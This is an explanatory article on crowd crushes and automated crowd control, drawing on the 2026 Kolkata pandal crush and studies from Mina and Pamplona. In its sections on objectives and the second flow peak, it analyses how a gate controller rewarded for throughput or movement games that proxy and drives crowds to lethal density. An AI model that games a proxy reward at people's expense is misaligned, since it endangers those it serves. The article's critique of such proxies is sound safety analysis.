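# Automated crowd control and the limits of flow as an objective

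## How do crowds kill people, and what can a controller change?

Crowd control means keeping large numbers of people safe and moving at places such as stations, stadiums, festivals and pilgrimage sites. Stewards and police have mostly done it by eye and by radio. Software now does part of the job. Cameras and other sensors count people, and a program estimates how full each area is, then advises staff or, in some designs, sets gates and signs itself. A controller is the person or program that decides how to set the gates and signs, based on observations of the crowd. The worst outcome a controller has to prevent is a crush, in which compression injures or kills people, whether they are standing or have fallen.

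On 17 October 2026, during the Hindu festival of Durga Puja, a crush killed 19 people and injured 25 others at the Chorbagan pandal, in a narrow lane in north Kolkata. Pandals are temporary pavilions that neighbourhoods put up for the festival to house an idol of the goddess Durga. It was raining, and one visitor quoted in Stephen N R's *Kolkata stampede* (2026) said that nobody inside wanted to come out while people at the entrance kept pushing to get in. According to preliminary police findings reported in Daily Pioneer's *Chorbagan stampede* (2026), the trouble began at the exit. Visitors stayed near the gate to keep dry, the crowd grew, people jostled, and the first person fell about 11 feet (3.4 metres) from the way out.

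Anindita Roy Saraswati, the retired judge who heads the state's inquiry, inspected the site five days later. IANS's *Entry and exit routes were pathetically narrow* (2026) reports that she found the entrance and exit very narrow and the lighting poor, and that police told her the emergency exit had been shut. She said it was too early to draw conclusions. Her panel has three months to report (IANS, *Kolkata Durga Puja stampede*, 2026), so parts of this account may change.

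### Density, speed and flow

Density is the number of people per square metre, averaged over a stated area. For an adult on foot, the numbers mean roughly this:

| People per square metre | Floor per person | Freedom to move |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 m², a square 71 cm on each side | Can walk, slower than on an empty street, and can change direction with some care |
| 4 | 0.25 m², a square 50 cm on each side | Can shuffle forward; brushing against others is hard to avoid |
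| 6 | 0.17 m², a square 41 cm on each side | Touches neighbours on several sides and has little choice of where to step |
| 9 | 0.11 m², a square 33 cm on each side | Cannot take a step of their own and goes wherever the crowd carries them |

Seen from above, an adult's body covers very roughly a tenth of a square metre, so at 9 people per square metre there is almost no bare floor left. Control goes before that point. *The Dynamics of Crowd Disasters* quotes the engineer John Fruin, who wrote that at about 7 people per square metre a crowd becomes "almost a fluid mass". (Coats, luggage and children all shift these figures.)

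The area over which density is measured matters because local density, the density around one point, typically within about a metre, can be far above the average for a whole square or street. In the pilgrimage crowds that *The Dynamics of Crowd Disasters* examined, the average rarely went above 6 people per square metre, while local values varied considerably.

*Glossary for Research on Human Crowd Dynamics* (Adrian, Amos and colleagues, 2025) defines crowding as a subjective experience of too little space, and notes that people who feel they belong to the same group, such as worshippers or fans, may accept or even enjoy a closeness that would bother them among strangers. A controller who waits for complaints could therefore act too late.

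Speed is how fast people move, in metres per second. Flow is the number of people who cross a line per metre of its width per second, and it equals density times speed:

flow = density × speed

Suppose people enter a station concourse at a density of 2 per square metre, walking at 0.6 metres per second. The flow is density times speed, or 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 people per metre of width per second. If the entrance is 5 metres wide, 6 people come through each second, or 360 a minute. This total is the throughput, the number of people who pass a gate, route or site per unit of time, whatever its width. *Crowd turbulence* (Helbing, Johansson and Al-Abideen, 2007) notes that designers often base walkways and evacuation studies on the flow formula.

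People slow down as a crowd gets denser. Flow rises at first because the extra people outweigh the lost speed, but past some density it falls. Researchers call the measured relation between density and speed, or density and flow, the fundamental diagram. Its shape differs between places and crowds, and Adrian and colleagues warn against applying a curve from one setting to another without allowing for those differences.

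### Two ways to die in a crush

The first is compressive asphyxia, which can kill a person who is still upright. The ribs and belly need room to expand when a person breathes in. In a packed crowd, the surrounding bodies, walls and barriers press on the chest, and if they press hard enough, the lungs cannot fill. No single person needs to push hard. When a long column of people leans forward a little, each person passes on the push from behind and adds some of their own. The force therefore grows towards the front, where there may be a wall or a closed gate, while people at the back notice only a slow queue.

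The other way crowds kill people is progressive collapse. People in a very dense crowd partly hold each other up. When somebody faints or trips, their neighbours lose that support and tip into the gap, and the people behind, who are still under pressure, fall on top of them. Adrian and colleagues describe a related chain in which a person losing balance grabs or shoves others while trying to recover and knocks them off balance too. People at the bottom of a pile suffocate under the weight of those above or are injured when others step on them.

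The Kolkata stampede seems to have involved both falls and compression. *Kolkata Durga Puja Stampede* (Sam, 2026) reports that preliminary autopsies attributed most of the deaths to traumatic asphyxia, which is suffocation from outside pressure on the chest. In at least six of the dead, broken ribs had pierced the lungs. Rediff's *Post-Mortem Reveals Asphyxia As Primary Cause In Kolkata Stampede* (2026) cites a senior health official for the same cause of death. The injuries show how hard the crowd pressed but not how many victims were still on their feet when it happened, and police say that several visitors stumbled over one another.

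### Why researchers avoid "stampede" and "panic"

Nearly every headline about Kolkata used the word "stampede", which most crowd researchers would prefer to avoid. A stampede is a sudden mass rush, usually away from something, but in most disasters called stampedes people had no room to rush. Adrian and colleagues say that the vast majority are better described as crushes, in which high density suffocates people. *How crowd accidents are reported in the news media* (2023) traces both "stampede" and "panic" to animal behaviour and suggests that this origin explains some of the objection to them.

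"Panic" is also ambiguous. It can mean a feeling, an exaggerated belief about a threat, or selfish and uncontrolled behaviour, and reports rarely make clear which. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a frightened person overreacted, given what that person knew. Studies of emergency evacuations have also repeatedly found strangers helping each other. The word also shifts blame from the organisers to the dead, because it implies that the remedy is a calmer public, even if the cause was density and somebody let too many people into too small a space.

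Research on crowd disasters still refers to panic and rushing. The abstract of the 2007 paper by Helbing and colleagues opens with "the panic stampede". *Saving Human Lives* (2014) accepts that a crowd rushing at a bottleneck can end in a crush, but maintains that many disasters begin without a rush.

Kolkata is an awkward case because there may have been a real scare. In video from the pandal, someone on a loudspeaker apparently urges visitors to leave because the structure is about to collapse. By late October police had arrested two people over such an announcement, and IANS, reporting on the inquiry's first day, treated it as the trigger. Stephen N R, writing the day after the deaths, noted that investigators had not established whether the warning was accurate or whether it caused the crush. Even if the warning did set people moving, fear alone doesn't explain 19 deaths, because a frightened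 crowd with a wide, open exit mostly gets out. At Chorbagan the exit was narrow and already clogged, and the emergency exit was apparently shut.

### What a controller can change

On the day of an event, a controller can adjust a fairly short list of things:

- Gates. Staff or a program can open them, close them or slow the rate of entry.
- Barriers, which can lengthen a queue, keep streams of people apart, or divide a crowd into blocks so that a push in one block does not travel into the next.
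- One-way routes, so that people leaving do not meet people arriving.
- Timed release. Organisers can let groups go at intervals, for example one stand of a stadium after another.
- Train stops. An operator can run trains through a full station without stopping, or send extra ones to empty a platform.
- Messages over loudspeakers, signs and phones.

Controllers can send messages quickly and with little effort, but messages can do harm. The Kolkata announcer told people inside to get out and people outside to stay out. Staying out would have helped if people had done it, but anyone inside who obeyed headed towards an exit that couldn't take them.

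Much of the danger is already in place before anyone starts monitoring the crowd. Outlook India's *When Crowds Turn Deadly* (2026) lists hazards from the 2014 guide of India's National Disaster Management Authority, including attendance above the estimate, narrow entrances and exits, inadequate holding areas and weak barricades. A controller can't widen a lane during the event, but may be able to get an emergency exit unlocked if someone with the key is already there.

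A controller also can do little for people who are already packed together. Once there is no space between bodies, people lose control of their own movements, so they cannot follow an instruction to step back. Helbing and colleagues, who studied video of the pilgrimage near Mecca where a crush killed hundreds in 2006, called the violent motion of such a crowd "impossible to control". People at the back or sides have to move away first, and the pressure in the middle takes time to ease.

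The useful actions therefore come early, and usually some distance from the danger. Suppose again that six people enter the concourse each second, and that it measures 300 square metres and already holds 600 people, or 2 per square metre. The exit is 2.5 metres wide, so at the same flow of 1.2 people per metre per second it lets out 3 people a second. The hall therefore gains 3 people every second, and after 400 seconds, a little under seven minutes, it holds 1,800 people, or 6 per square metre. (In a real hall this would take somewhat longer, because people would enter more slowly as the space filled.) Closing the gate in the second minute is an inconvenience, but by the seventh it may be too late for the people against the far wall.

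### Objectives, rewards and Goodhart's law

Before a program can control that entrance gate, an engineer has to decide what it should aim for. The objective is the intended outcome, which is for everybody to reach their train unhurt and without a pointless wait. No sensor measures that directly, so the engineer picks a proxy objective, a measurable quantity that the program optimises instead. Entrance throughput is a natural choice. In reinforcement learning, a method in which a program improves by trial and error, the engineer turns the proxy into a reward, the number that training pushes the program to maximise. The reward could be one point for each person who comes through the gate. A constraint is a condition that the program must satisfy even if breaking it would earn more points, for instance that the concourse never holds more than 900 people (3 per square metre).

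If the gate stays open for all 400 seconds, 2,400 people come in and the program earns 2,400 points. A program under the constraint lets the number of people in the hall reach 900 after 100 seconds, then admits only as many as leave, and earns 1,500 points. In both cases 1,200 people get out to the trains, because the exit limits the flow. The higher-scoring program gets nobody to the trains sooner, and it leaves 1,800 people in the hall instead of 900. Awarding the points at the exit would not fix this, since the two programs would then tie.

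Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to become a worse guide to what people care about once someone uses it as a target. Entrance throughput may have been a good sign of a well-run station for years, while staff also watched the hall and closed the gate when it looked full, but a program rewarded only for throughput has no reason to close the gate.

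Penalising the program for deaths would teach it little, because it would rarely receive the penalty. Kolkata had around 3,500 pandals in 2026, according to ABC News' *Stampede at a popular Hindu festival in eastern India kills 19* (2026). If each had a counter that took one flow reading a minute for ten hours, the city would collect 2.1 million readings in an evening. On 17 October, the record of deaths would have gained one entry, from Chorbagan. A program learning from that record would receive the same zero for a pandal with wide exits as for one with a locked emergency exit where, by luck, nobody died.

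## When does flow stop telling a safe crowd from a dangerous one?

A flow reading from a pandal gate combines two facts about a crowd, how densely people stand and how fast they walk, and nobody can recover either one from the product alone. To see where the product comes from, picture a strip of floor one metre wide that leads up to a line, with everyone on it walking towards the line at the same speed, V. In t seconds each person covers V × t metres, so the people who cross in that time are those who started within V × t metres of the line. That stretch of the strip has an area of V × t square metres. At a density of ρ (the Greek letter rho) people per square metre, it holds ρ × V × t people. Dividing by the t seconds gives the flow, Q:

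Q = ρV

Because people walk at different speeds, V is the average speed of everyone on the strip at one moment. Some experimenters instead time how long people take to cover a fixed distance. Kretz, Lohmiller and Schlaich (2015), in *The Social Force Model and its Relation to the Kladek Formula*, point out that this method can never produce a speed of zero, since somebody who stands still never covers the distance. The method therefore overstates the speed of a jammed crowd.

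The equation is bookkeeping and holds for any crowd, safe or not. Flow becomes hard to interpret because V falls as ρ rises.

### One flow, two densities

Planning guidelines for walkways contain several versions of the fundamental diagram. One comes from the Zurich engineer Ulrich Weidmann. Weidmann (1993), in *Transporttechnik der Fussgänger*, drew on nearly 200 publications and made no field measurements of his own. He took the shape of his curve from a formula that H. Kladek had proposed in 1966 for cars on city streets:

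V = 1.34 × {1 − exp[−1.913 × (1/ρ − 1/5.4)]}

Here exp[x] means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. The 1.34 is the speed in metres per second of a person with nobody in the way, and 5.4 is the density, in people per square metre, at which walking stops. Weidmann chose 1.913 to make the curve match the data. In a nearly empty corridor 1/ρ is very large, so the exponential term almost vanishes and V is close to 1.34. At a density of 5.4 the exponential equals 1 and V is zero.

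Putting a few densities into the formula and multiplying each by its speed gives these flows:

| Density (people per m²) | Speed (m/s) | Flow (people per metre per second) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.30 | 0.65 |
| 0.9 | 1.11 | 1.00 |
| 1.75 | 0.70 | 1.22 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.19 |

A flow of about 1.0 can therefore come from two very different crowds. At 0.9 people per square metre, each person has more than a square metre of floor and walks at a normal pace. At 3 per square metre, each person has a third of a square metre and shuffles, and Weidmann estimates that people can no longer avoid touching one another at about 3 to 3.5. Since the highest flow on the curve is 1.22, an engineer who saw only a reading of 1.0 from a counter at the gate might conclude that the walkway had nearly a fifth of its capacity to spare, which would be true only for the first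 crowd.

Three people per square metre is not a lethal density, but the two crowds respond differently when more people arrive. Below 1.75 people per square metre, on what Weidmann calls the stable side of the curve, extra people raise the flow, so the walkway carries the newcomers away. Above 1.75, on the unstable side, extra people lower the flow, so fewer get out each second and the crowd starts to back up.

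If Weidmann's curve fully described crowd behaviour, a camera could easily tell the two crowds apart by also estimating either walking speed (1.11 versus 0.33 metres per second) or density.

The finding that flow rises and then falls as density increases is better established than the exact numbers. According to *Enhanced empirical data for the fundamental diagram and the flow through bottlenecks* (2008), most of the measurements above 1.8 people per square metre in Weidmann's collection come from people walking in several directions. Nearly all of the unstable side of his one-way curve is based on these measurements. Weidmann also reports that several authors put the maximum flow at 1.4 to 1.5, and that one experimenter got 2.25 from volunteers told to walk briskly and close together.

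Pilgrims fit the curve badly for a different reason. Aljohani (2015), in *Pilgrim crowd dynamics*, observed them on Ajyad Street, one of the busiest roads leading from the Holy Mosque in Mecca. Weidmann's model and the other standard models he tried did not match his observations convincingly, mostly because pilgrims walk more slowly than the density allows. A low flow may therefore mean a nearly empty street, a jam, or a street full of people in no hurry.

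### How quickly an approach fills

Suppose that people arrive at a 20-metre approach to an entrance at 1.2 per metre of width per second and leave through the entrance at 0.8. Each one-metre strip of the approach has an area of 20 square metres and gains 0.4 people a second, or 24 a minute. Spread over 20 square metres, that is an extra 1.2 people per square metre every minute. In general,

change in density per second = (inflow − outflow) / length of the approach

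An approach that starts at a comfortable 2 people per square metre reaches 4 after 100 seconds and 6 after 200. Width makes no difference because a wider approach gains more people but also has more floor space. A longer approach fills more slowly if people spread out along it, but they tend not to when they all want to be at the front.

Throughout those 200 seconds, a counter at the entrance would show a steady 0.8. Comparing it with a counter at the other end would reveal the problem at once, which is one reason to count people at both ends of a space.

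The example also understates the danger because it holds the outflow constant. On Weidmann's curve, the flow at 4 people per square metre is only 0.63 people per metre of width per second. If the outflow dropped to that rate while people kept arriving at 1.2 per metre per second, the density would rise by 1.7 people per square metre each minute instead of 1.2, so the crowd would fill up faster as it became denser.

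Helbing and Johansson (2013), in *Pedestrian, Crowd, and Evacuation Dynamics*, suggest why people keep walking into a space that is already filling. Someone who has stopped normally waits until there is room for a full stride. As people grow impatient, they settle for a shorter stride, so they creep forward even if nobody is getting out at the front. These steps of a few centimetres make the whole crowd denser.

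### What the cameras recorded at Mina

Most published measurements stop at 4 to 6 people per square metre, below the densities of the worst crowds. Footage from Mina, a few kilometres from the Holy Mosque, covers higher densities. Pilgrims go to Mina during the Hajj, the annual Muslim pilgrimage, to throw stones at a set of pillars. On 12 January 2006, a crush began in front of the entrance to the Jamarat Bridge, which many pilgrims used to reach the pillars. Helbing and Johansson list 363 deaths.

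*The Dynamics of Crowd Disasters* is the main study of that footage. The camera covered 27.7 by 22.5 metres of ground in front of an entrance 44 metres wide. A companion paper, *From Crowd Dynamics to Crowd Safety* (Johansson, Helbing and colleagues, 2008), describes the measurements in more detail. The camera stood on a 35-metre pole and pointed almost straight down, so people rarely hid one another. Each head covered only 15 to 25 pixels. Software searched every frame for round shapes, and a neural network trained on heads checked the candidates. The program then matched each head with its position in the next frame, an eighth of a second later, to calculate its velocity. For comparison, two people independently counted pedestrians in short slow-motion clips.

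The researchers put the accuracy at about 95%. They analysed only the 45 minutes from 11:45 to 12:30, and only the central 20 by 14 metres, to avoid errors near the edges of the picture. This gave them more than 30 million pairs of positions and velocities. At eight frames a second, 45 minutes contain 21,600 frames, so there were roughly 1,400 people in each frame, or 5 per square metre.

That is an average, and the study's more useful numbers are local. To find the density at a point, the researchers added up everyone nearby and gave less weight to people further off:

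local density = sum over all people of exp(−d²/R²) / (πR²)

In this formula, d is a person's distance from the point and R is a measuring radius, which the researchers mostly set to 1 metre. With that radius, someone standing at the point adds 0.32 people per square metre to the total, someone a metre away adds 0.12, and someone two metres away adds almost nothing.

Measured this way, the densest spots had about twice the average density, so a square with a tolerable-looking average of 5 people per square metre can contain places with 10. Johansson and colleagues conclude that the average in a large crowd should stay below 4, because the risk of injury depends on the density at the most crowded spot.

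For the first eight minutes of the recording, the crowd moved smoothly. At 11:53 the flow out of the filmed area dropped below 0.8 people per metre per second, and stop-and-go waves appeared. People halted, moved a little when a gap opened in front of them, and halted again, while the gaps travelled backwards through the crowd. The waves ran for more than 30 metres and continued for over 20 minutes. Helbing and colleagues report that the waves were 45 seconds apart, so a counter that reported once a minute would average over more than a full wave and show only a lower flow.

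At 12:19 the motion changed again. By then people were so tightly packed that the crowd carried them along and shoved them in all directions, including backwards. The researchers called this crowd turbulence, though a later study of the crowd at the San Fermín festival in Pamplona disputes that description. Some shoves moved people 12 metres or more. Long shoves were only moderately rarer than short ones. A shove twice as long was about a quarter as frequent, a pattern the researchers compared with the sizes of earthquakes. People stumbled, those behind them could not stop, and the fallen became obstacles for others.

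The accident began about ten minutes after the turbulence started and more than half an hour after the first waves. Helbing and colleagues put the start of the accident at 12:28 and give slightly different times for the warning signs, the first at 12:16.

The velocity map showed people from different directions merging in front of the entrance, and the researchers think this merging acted as a bottleneck. None of the usual explanations fitted well. The ground was flat and practically open, no significant stream of people was coming the other way, and the stoning ritual itself did not cause the waves. Clogging of the kind that blocks a narrow door is hard to imagine across 44 metres.

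### Was the drop in flow a usable warning?

The drop at 11:53 came 35 minutes before people began to fall, a long time compared with the accumulation example, so flow did carry some information at Mina. But 0.8 is a poor alarm threshold on its own. On Weidmann's curve, a flow of 0.8 fits a density of about 0.65 people per square metre as well as one of about 3.5, so an alarm set at that value would go off every time the approach was nearly empty. The drop at Mina was a sign of danger because the approach was already full.

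The total flow would not have looked alarming either. If 0.8 people per metre per second passed across the whole 44-metre entrance, about 35 people would get through every second, or 2,100 a minute. Few places in the world handle that many, and a manager watching throughput might have been pleased.

The local measurements raise a more serious problem for anyone who wants to run a crowd at its maximum flow, because local flow fell to a third or less of its previous value once local density passed 6 people per square metre. Weidmann's flow peaks at 1.75 people per square metre and then declines gradually. *Large-scale pedestrian flow experiments under high-density conditions* (Jin, Jiang and colleagues, 2017) describes flow at Mina as rising slowly up to about 5 people per square metre and then suddenly dropping. To push flow to its peak there without causing the drop, a controller would have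 needed to know the local density to within about one person per square metre.

Body size explains part of the difference between the curves. Pilgrims are on average smaller than the Europeans and North Americans measured in most of the older studies. The Mina speeds agree with Weidmann's if every Mina density is multiplied by 0.7, so 6 people per square metre at Mina corresponds to about 4.2 on his scale.

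Johansson and colleagues recommend that organisers keep the flow 30% below capacity, because flow varies a lot from moment to moment and queues become very long as arrivals approach the maximum. Applied to Weidmann's maximum, the rule gives 0.86 people per metre per second. This makes sense as a limit on how many people a gate lets in, but it would be close to useless as a limit on the flow measured in the crowd, since crowds at 0.7 and 3.4 people per square metre both meet it, and a crowd at 5 meets it easily.

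### Crowd pressure

Since neither density nor average motion picked out the place where the accident began, the researchers looked for a quantity that did. They settled on crowd pressure, which is density multiplied by the variance of velocity:

P = ρ × Var(V)

Variance measures how widely velocities scatter around their average. It averages the squared differences, so its unit is metres squared per second squared. Crowd pressure is this variance multiplied by the number of people per square metre, which gives a unit of 1/s². It is zero in a packed crowd that stands still, and also in one where everyone moves forward at the same velocity. It becomes large when many people are close together and get thrown about.

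The researchers used it in two ways. To make a map, they calculated how much the velocity at each place changed over time, and the highest values were in the area where people stumbled. To make a timeline, they calculated how much velocities differed from place to place at each moment. That value passed 0.02/s² at 12:19, when the turbulence began, and peaked as the accident started.

At 6 people per square metre, the danger threshold of 0.02/s² corresponds to velocities that scatter by only about 6 centimetres per second. The threshold can be this low because the velocities are themselves averages over the people around each point. Individual walking speeds in ordinary foot traffic scatter by 0.26 metres per second, according to Weidmann, so without averaging, the crowd pressure at 1 person per square metre would be 1 × 0.26², or about 0.07/s². This is more than three times the danger threshold,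 on a street where everyone is safe. Averaging over neighbours removes most of these individual differences, and a larger measuring radius removes more of them. The 0.02 threshold therefore applies to one particular way of processing video, and Johansson and colleagues say that anyone who uses it elsewhere has to recalibrate it. The same is true of the flow threshold of 0.8.

Crowd pressure is calculated from movement recorded by cameras and is not a force. Nobody measured how hard people pressed on one another. The researchers thought mechanical pressure probably rises with crowd pressure, at least on average. But a person pinned against a barrier in a crowd that hardly moves could suffocate while crowd pressure stayed low.

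The researchers set the threshold after the fact, using footage of a single disaster. Their one useful comparison was a set of recordings from the same location in 2005, which showed similar patterns but lower pressures in a year without an accident. This is encouraging, but two pilgrimages at one entrance are too few to show how often an alarm set at 0.02/s² would give false alarms or miss a crush.

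Crowd pressure also gives a late warning, because ten minutes is not long to relieve a crowd in which people can no longer choose where to step. Johansson and colleagues want organisers to act by the time stop-and-go waves appear, and they treat crowd pressure as a further, more serious sign.

### The second peak

At Mina, flow had a second maximum at 9 people per square metre, whereas on Weidmann's curve speed and flow both fall to zero at the high-density end of the fundamental diagram. People at Mina never stopped moving for long, even at 10 per square metre. Their average speed fell until local density reached about 7 and then stayed roughly constant. Flow is density times speed (Q = ρV), so at constant speed it rises in proportion to density. At a round figure of 0.1 metres per second, for example, flow is 0.7 people per metre of width per second at a density of 7, and 0.9 at a density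 of 9.

Helbing and colleagues took the constant speed as a sign that people had partly lost control of their movement and that the crowd was moving as a mass. If so, the rising flow came from people being carried along by those around them.

Suppose a program controls an entrance gate and is rewarded for flow. It opens or closes the gate a little, waits, and keeps the change if the flow rose. At 4 people per square metre this does no harm, because on the Mina curve the flow is still rising towards its first and higher peak. Later, a surge of arrivals pushes the density past 6 and the flow collapses. The program should now close the gate, but that would raise the flow only after enough people had got out. Meanwhile, the people already inside keep edging forward and the density keeps climbing.

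Once density reaches 8 people per square metre, the reward favours more crowding. Flow has a minimum at about 7, so from 8 it rises if the crowd gets slightly denser and falls if the crowd thins slightly. A program that looks only one step ahead will therefore open the gate. It will settle at 9 people per square metre, where nobody can take a step of their own, and any small attempt to thin out the crowd will lower its score. To return to the first peak, its score would have to fall for a while.

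A program that planned further ahead, or had the whole curve in memory, could work out that the first peak is higher and move towards it. It would avoid the trap at 9 but then stay at around 5, next to the collapse.

This thought experiment relies heavily on the curve. Its points come from different places and moments within one crowd, and they show which flows occurred at which densities. Nobody tested whether letting more people into a crowd at 8 per square metre would raise the flow, and such a test would be unsafe.

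The researchers calculated flow from the size of the local velocity and ignored its direction, so a shove backwards adds as much as a step towards the bridge. In a turbulent crowd, some of the flow at 9 people per square metre could therefore be people being thrown back and forth. A camera program that is rewarded for total movement would include this motion, making it more dangerous than a gate counter that excludes most of it by subtracting the people who go back from those who go forward.

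Johansson and colleagues ask whether the second rise might be an artefact of their method. A particular problem was that many pilgrims used umbrellas against the sun around noon, which hid the people beneath them and made the measured density nearby too low. To correct for this, the team discarded the lowest 95% of local density readings before drawing its local curves. Changing that cut-off had little effect on speed but a large effect on flow, especially at intermediate densities. A larger measuring radius lowered both the highest densities and the highest flows.

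They still believe the rise is real, mainly because the videos show people moving at every density, even after the accident had started, as they tried to get out. They also base an argument on waves. In the standard theory of traffic flow, a small disturbance travels at a speed equal to the slope of the flow-density curve, so disturbances move backwards through the crowd where the curve falls and forwards where it rises. A curve that falls and then rises again allows movement in both directions, and people in very dense crowds have reported shocks that carried them several metres.

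Other studies disagree about whether flow has a second peak at high density. *How many people can simultaneously move through a pedestrian space?* (2019) reviews a large number of fundamental diagrams and finds agreement on a single flow maximum, but reports that the shape of the curve close to a standstill is "still heavily debated". Bartoli, Cacace and colleagues (2024), in *A Macroscopic Pedestrian Model with Variable Maximal Density*, treat the "double hump" as an observed feature of real crowds. In their model, pushing raises the density that a crowd can reach, which gives the curve a long tail at its congested end. This tail resembles the double hump but doesn't quite match it. Jin and colleagues describe the flow at Mina above 6 people per square metre as low and almost constant, so the second peak can't be very tall.

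Jin and colleagues also ran the closest thing to a test. In December 2016, they had up to 235 students at a time walk round a ring-shaped corridor of about 26 square metres on a campus of Southeast University in China. Plastic stools marked the edges, a drone filmed from above, and density reached 9 people per square metre. The researchers told the students to walk normally when there was room and otherwise to move forward as far as they could. As density increased, average flow rose, fell, levelled off and then fell again, with no second peak.

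The experiment doesn't refute the Mina result. Each of its points is an average over the whole ring and a whole run, whereas the Mina curve is local. The students behind plastic stools also had no destination and no crowd of thousands behind them. Surroundings seem to matter a great deal. In another Chinese experiment that Jin and colleagues review, four streams of people met at a crossing of 3.2 by 3.2 metres. Local density reached 10 people per square metre, and the flow was much larger than at Mina, possibly because people could walk into nearly empty corridors on the other side.

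In the ring, the flow varied most at the highest densities. At moderate densities it stayed fairly steady from one 15-second interval to the next. In the run with 235 students, it was very low for two minutes and reached zero after about 2 minutes 45 seconds. It then jumped to about 0.6 people per metre per second and stayed there for about two minutes before falling again. Weidmann's curve gives the same flow for a corridor with less than one person for every two square metres.

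## Is there a density at which every crowd becomes dangerous?

An engineer who no longer trusts flow could give the controller a density limit instead, like the cap of 3 people per square metre in the station concourse. Software can check a limit easily, and staff understand it. But the number is hard to choose because most dense crowds disperse without injuries. *Exploring Dense Crowd Dynamics* (Chatagnon, Tordeux and Chraibi, 2025) reviews research on such crowds and treats how to recognise when the risk becomes critical as an open question.

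Some of the best measurements of a crowd becoming very dense come from the Chupinazo, the opening ceremony of the San Fermín festival in Pamplona, Spain. Every year on 6 July, more than 5,000 people fill the Plaza Consistorial for it. The ceremony is more than a century old, and according to Physics Today's *Dense crowds follow their own rules* (2025), nobody has ever reported a serious injury there.

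### Four years above a square in Pamplona

Gu, Guiselin and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of collective oscillations in massive human crowds*, analysed the hour before the ceremony in 2019, 2022, 2023 and 2024. They filmed from fourth- and fifth-floor balconies above a square about 50 metres long and 20 metres wide. A neural network located people's heads, and its count for a whole picture differed from a manual count by less than 5%. The density figures exclude 2019 because that year's images were not good enough.

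To measure velocity, the researchers borrowed a technique from fluid mechanics. A program divides each image into patches about 1.5 metres across and measures how far the pattern in each patch moves in about half a second. The program doesn't have to recognise or follow individuals, which helps when heads are hard to tell apart.

As the square filled, average density rose steadily to almost 6 people per square metre at noon, when the festival opened, and local density reached 9 in places. People moved only a little at first. About 30 minutes before the opening, when average density reached 4.0 ± 0.5 people per square metre, groups of hundreds began to drift together in slow orbits. This motion, called a collective oscillation, occurs in dense, confined crowds, and it grew stronger as more people arrived. Nobody appeared to be pushing on purpose, and people tried to protect themselves from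 the crowd.

The orbits had a regular period. The strongest rhythm in the velocities had an angular frequency of 0.35 radians per second, and a full circle is 2π radians, so one orbit took

2π / 0.35 ≈ 18 seconds

No sound, signal or outside push set this period, which is much longer than a step or any other human movement. The direction of motion kept rotating while the speed rose and fell irregularly, so people were moving in rough circles, not swaying to and fro. At 0.2 metres per second, the middle of the range on the researchers' speed maps, a person covers 3.6 metres in one orbit, which makes a circle a little over a metre across. Groups went clockwise about as often as anticlockwise.

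A moving group of several hundred people can be dangerous because together they can weigh more than 10 tonnes, and no one among them can stop the group if there is a wall in its way.

Gu and colleagues also found no correlation between local speed and local density, and they conclude that the fundamental diagram does not apply to a crowd like this one. With Weidmann's curve, an operator can estimate density from the speeds a camera measures, but this would not have worked in Pamplona. Over the hour, the crowd moved more as it filled up, whereas on Weidmann's curve speed falls as density rises. A program rewarded for total movement would have given the square its best scores in the last minutes before noon, although people were not travelling anywhere.

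### Why would a waiting crowd go in circles?

The researchers explain the orbits by treating the crowd as a single soft mass. Its motion follows Newton's second law:

change in velocity per second = p − γv − ku

Here v is the crowd's velocity and u is how far it has moved from its resting position. The term γv (gamma times v) is drag from the ground. The term ku is the resistance of the walls and the people packed against them, which grows as the crowd moves further from rest. The term p is the push from people's feet, per unit of mass.

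In the model, this push tends to line up with the direction in which the crowd is already moving, which strengthens the movement. It also tends to turn away from that direction, towards the opposite one. If the crowd drifts north, for example, the push adds to the drift but turns a little to the east, and the crowd follows it. The push then turns further, towards the south, and continues round the compass. The walls keep the crowd from wandering off, so it circles over the same patch of ground.

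In a sparse crowd, drag and confinement are stronger than the windsock effect, and any drift dies out. Once the windsock effect is strong enough, standing still becomes unstable and the circling starts. The threshold in the equations is a strength of the windsock effect, so the theory does not give the density at which circling starts. The figure of 4 people per square metre comes from the videos alone.

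The evidence that walls matter comes from the minutes after the opening, when security staff divided the crowd to let the orchestras through. The crowd was 23.1 metres across at its narrowest before the split, and the two halves were 10.0 and 9.1 metres across. Both halves circled faster than the whole crowd had. Frequency multiplied by width was consistent across all three, so the period grows in proportion to the width. A period of 18 seconds at 23.1 metres implies about 8 seconds at 10 metres.

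*Nature* published the referees' reports and the researchers' replies in a *Peer Review File*. One referee called the observations excellent but never accepted the theory. This referee found it odd to explain an almost stationary crowd by active friction with the ground, and suggested that people might be shuffling into gaps as newcomers arrived, or trying to stay close to their friends. Another asked whether the stream of people from the side streets could be stirring the crowd. The researchers replied that the stream would have to arrive in regular pulses to produce a regular period, and that the speed would then pulse too, which it did not. This is a good answer about the side streets, but it doesn't explain why feet would push the way the equations require. *Physics Today* describes the physical origin of the weathercock term as "still murky".

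*When legs and bodies synchronize* (Chatagnon, Chraibi and colleagues, 2026) offers a different explanation, based on balance. Each simulated person has an upper body and a pair of legs that can move separately. If the upper body gets ahead of the legs, it topples further, and the legs step to get back underneath it. Neighbours' upper bodies push each other apart, as do their legs, so one person's stumble disturbs the next.

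The researchers placed 196 of these people in a square of 7 by 7 metres, or 4 per square metre. The square had no walls, and anyone who left on one side came back in on the opposite side. When people toppled quickly and recovered slowly, they all began to circle together, about once every 12 seconds. With other settings for balance, people at the same density stood almost still in a regular grid, formed waves that crossed the square diagonally, or moved with no order.

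If balance works this way, crowds can circle without walls, and two equally dense crowds can behave very differently because people in one keep their balance better. Tired or drunk people might start to circle sooner, although the researchers did not simulate that. Their model is a demonstration so far. They have not fitted it to measurements, its simulated people cannot fall over, and it does not explain why the period in Pamplona changed with the width of the crowd.

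### Turbulent or periodic?

In July 2010, a crush at the main entrance to the Love Parade, a music festival in Duisburg, Germany, killed 21 people and injured more than 500. *Crowd Disasters as Systemic Failures* (2012), by Helbing and Mukerji, identifies crowd turbulence in videos of the entrance from about 16:34, and across almost the whole width of the ramp by about 16:53. Gu and colleagues analysed two clips of the organiser's camera footage and found the same kind of orbits as in Pamplona. They conclude that "crowd quakes", another common name for these violent movements, "are not turbulent but periodic."

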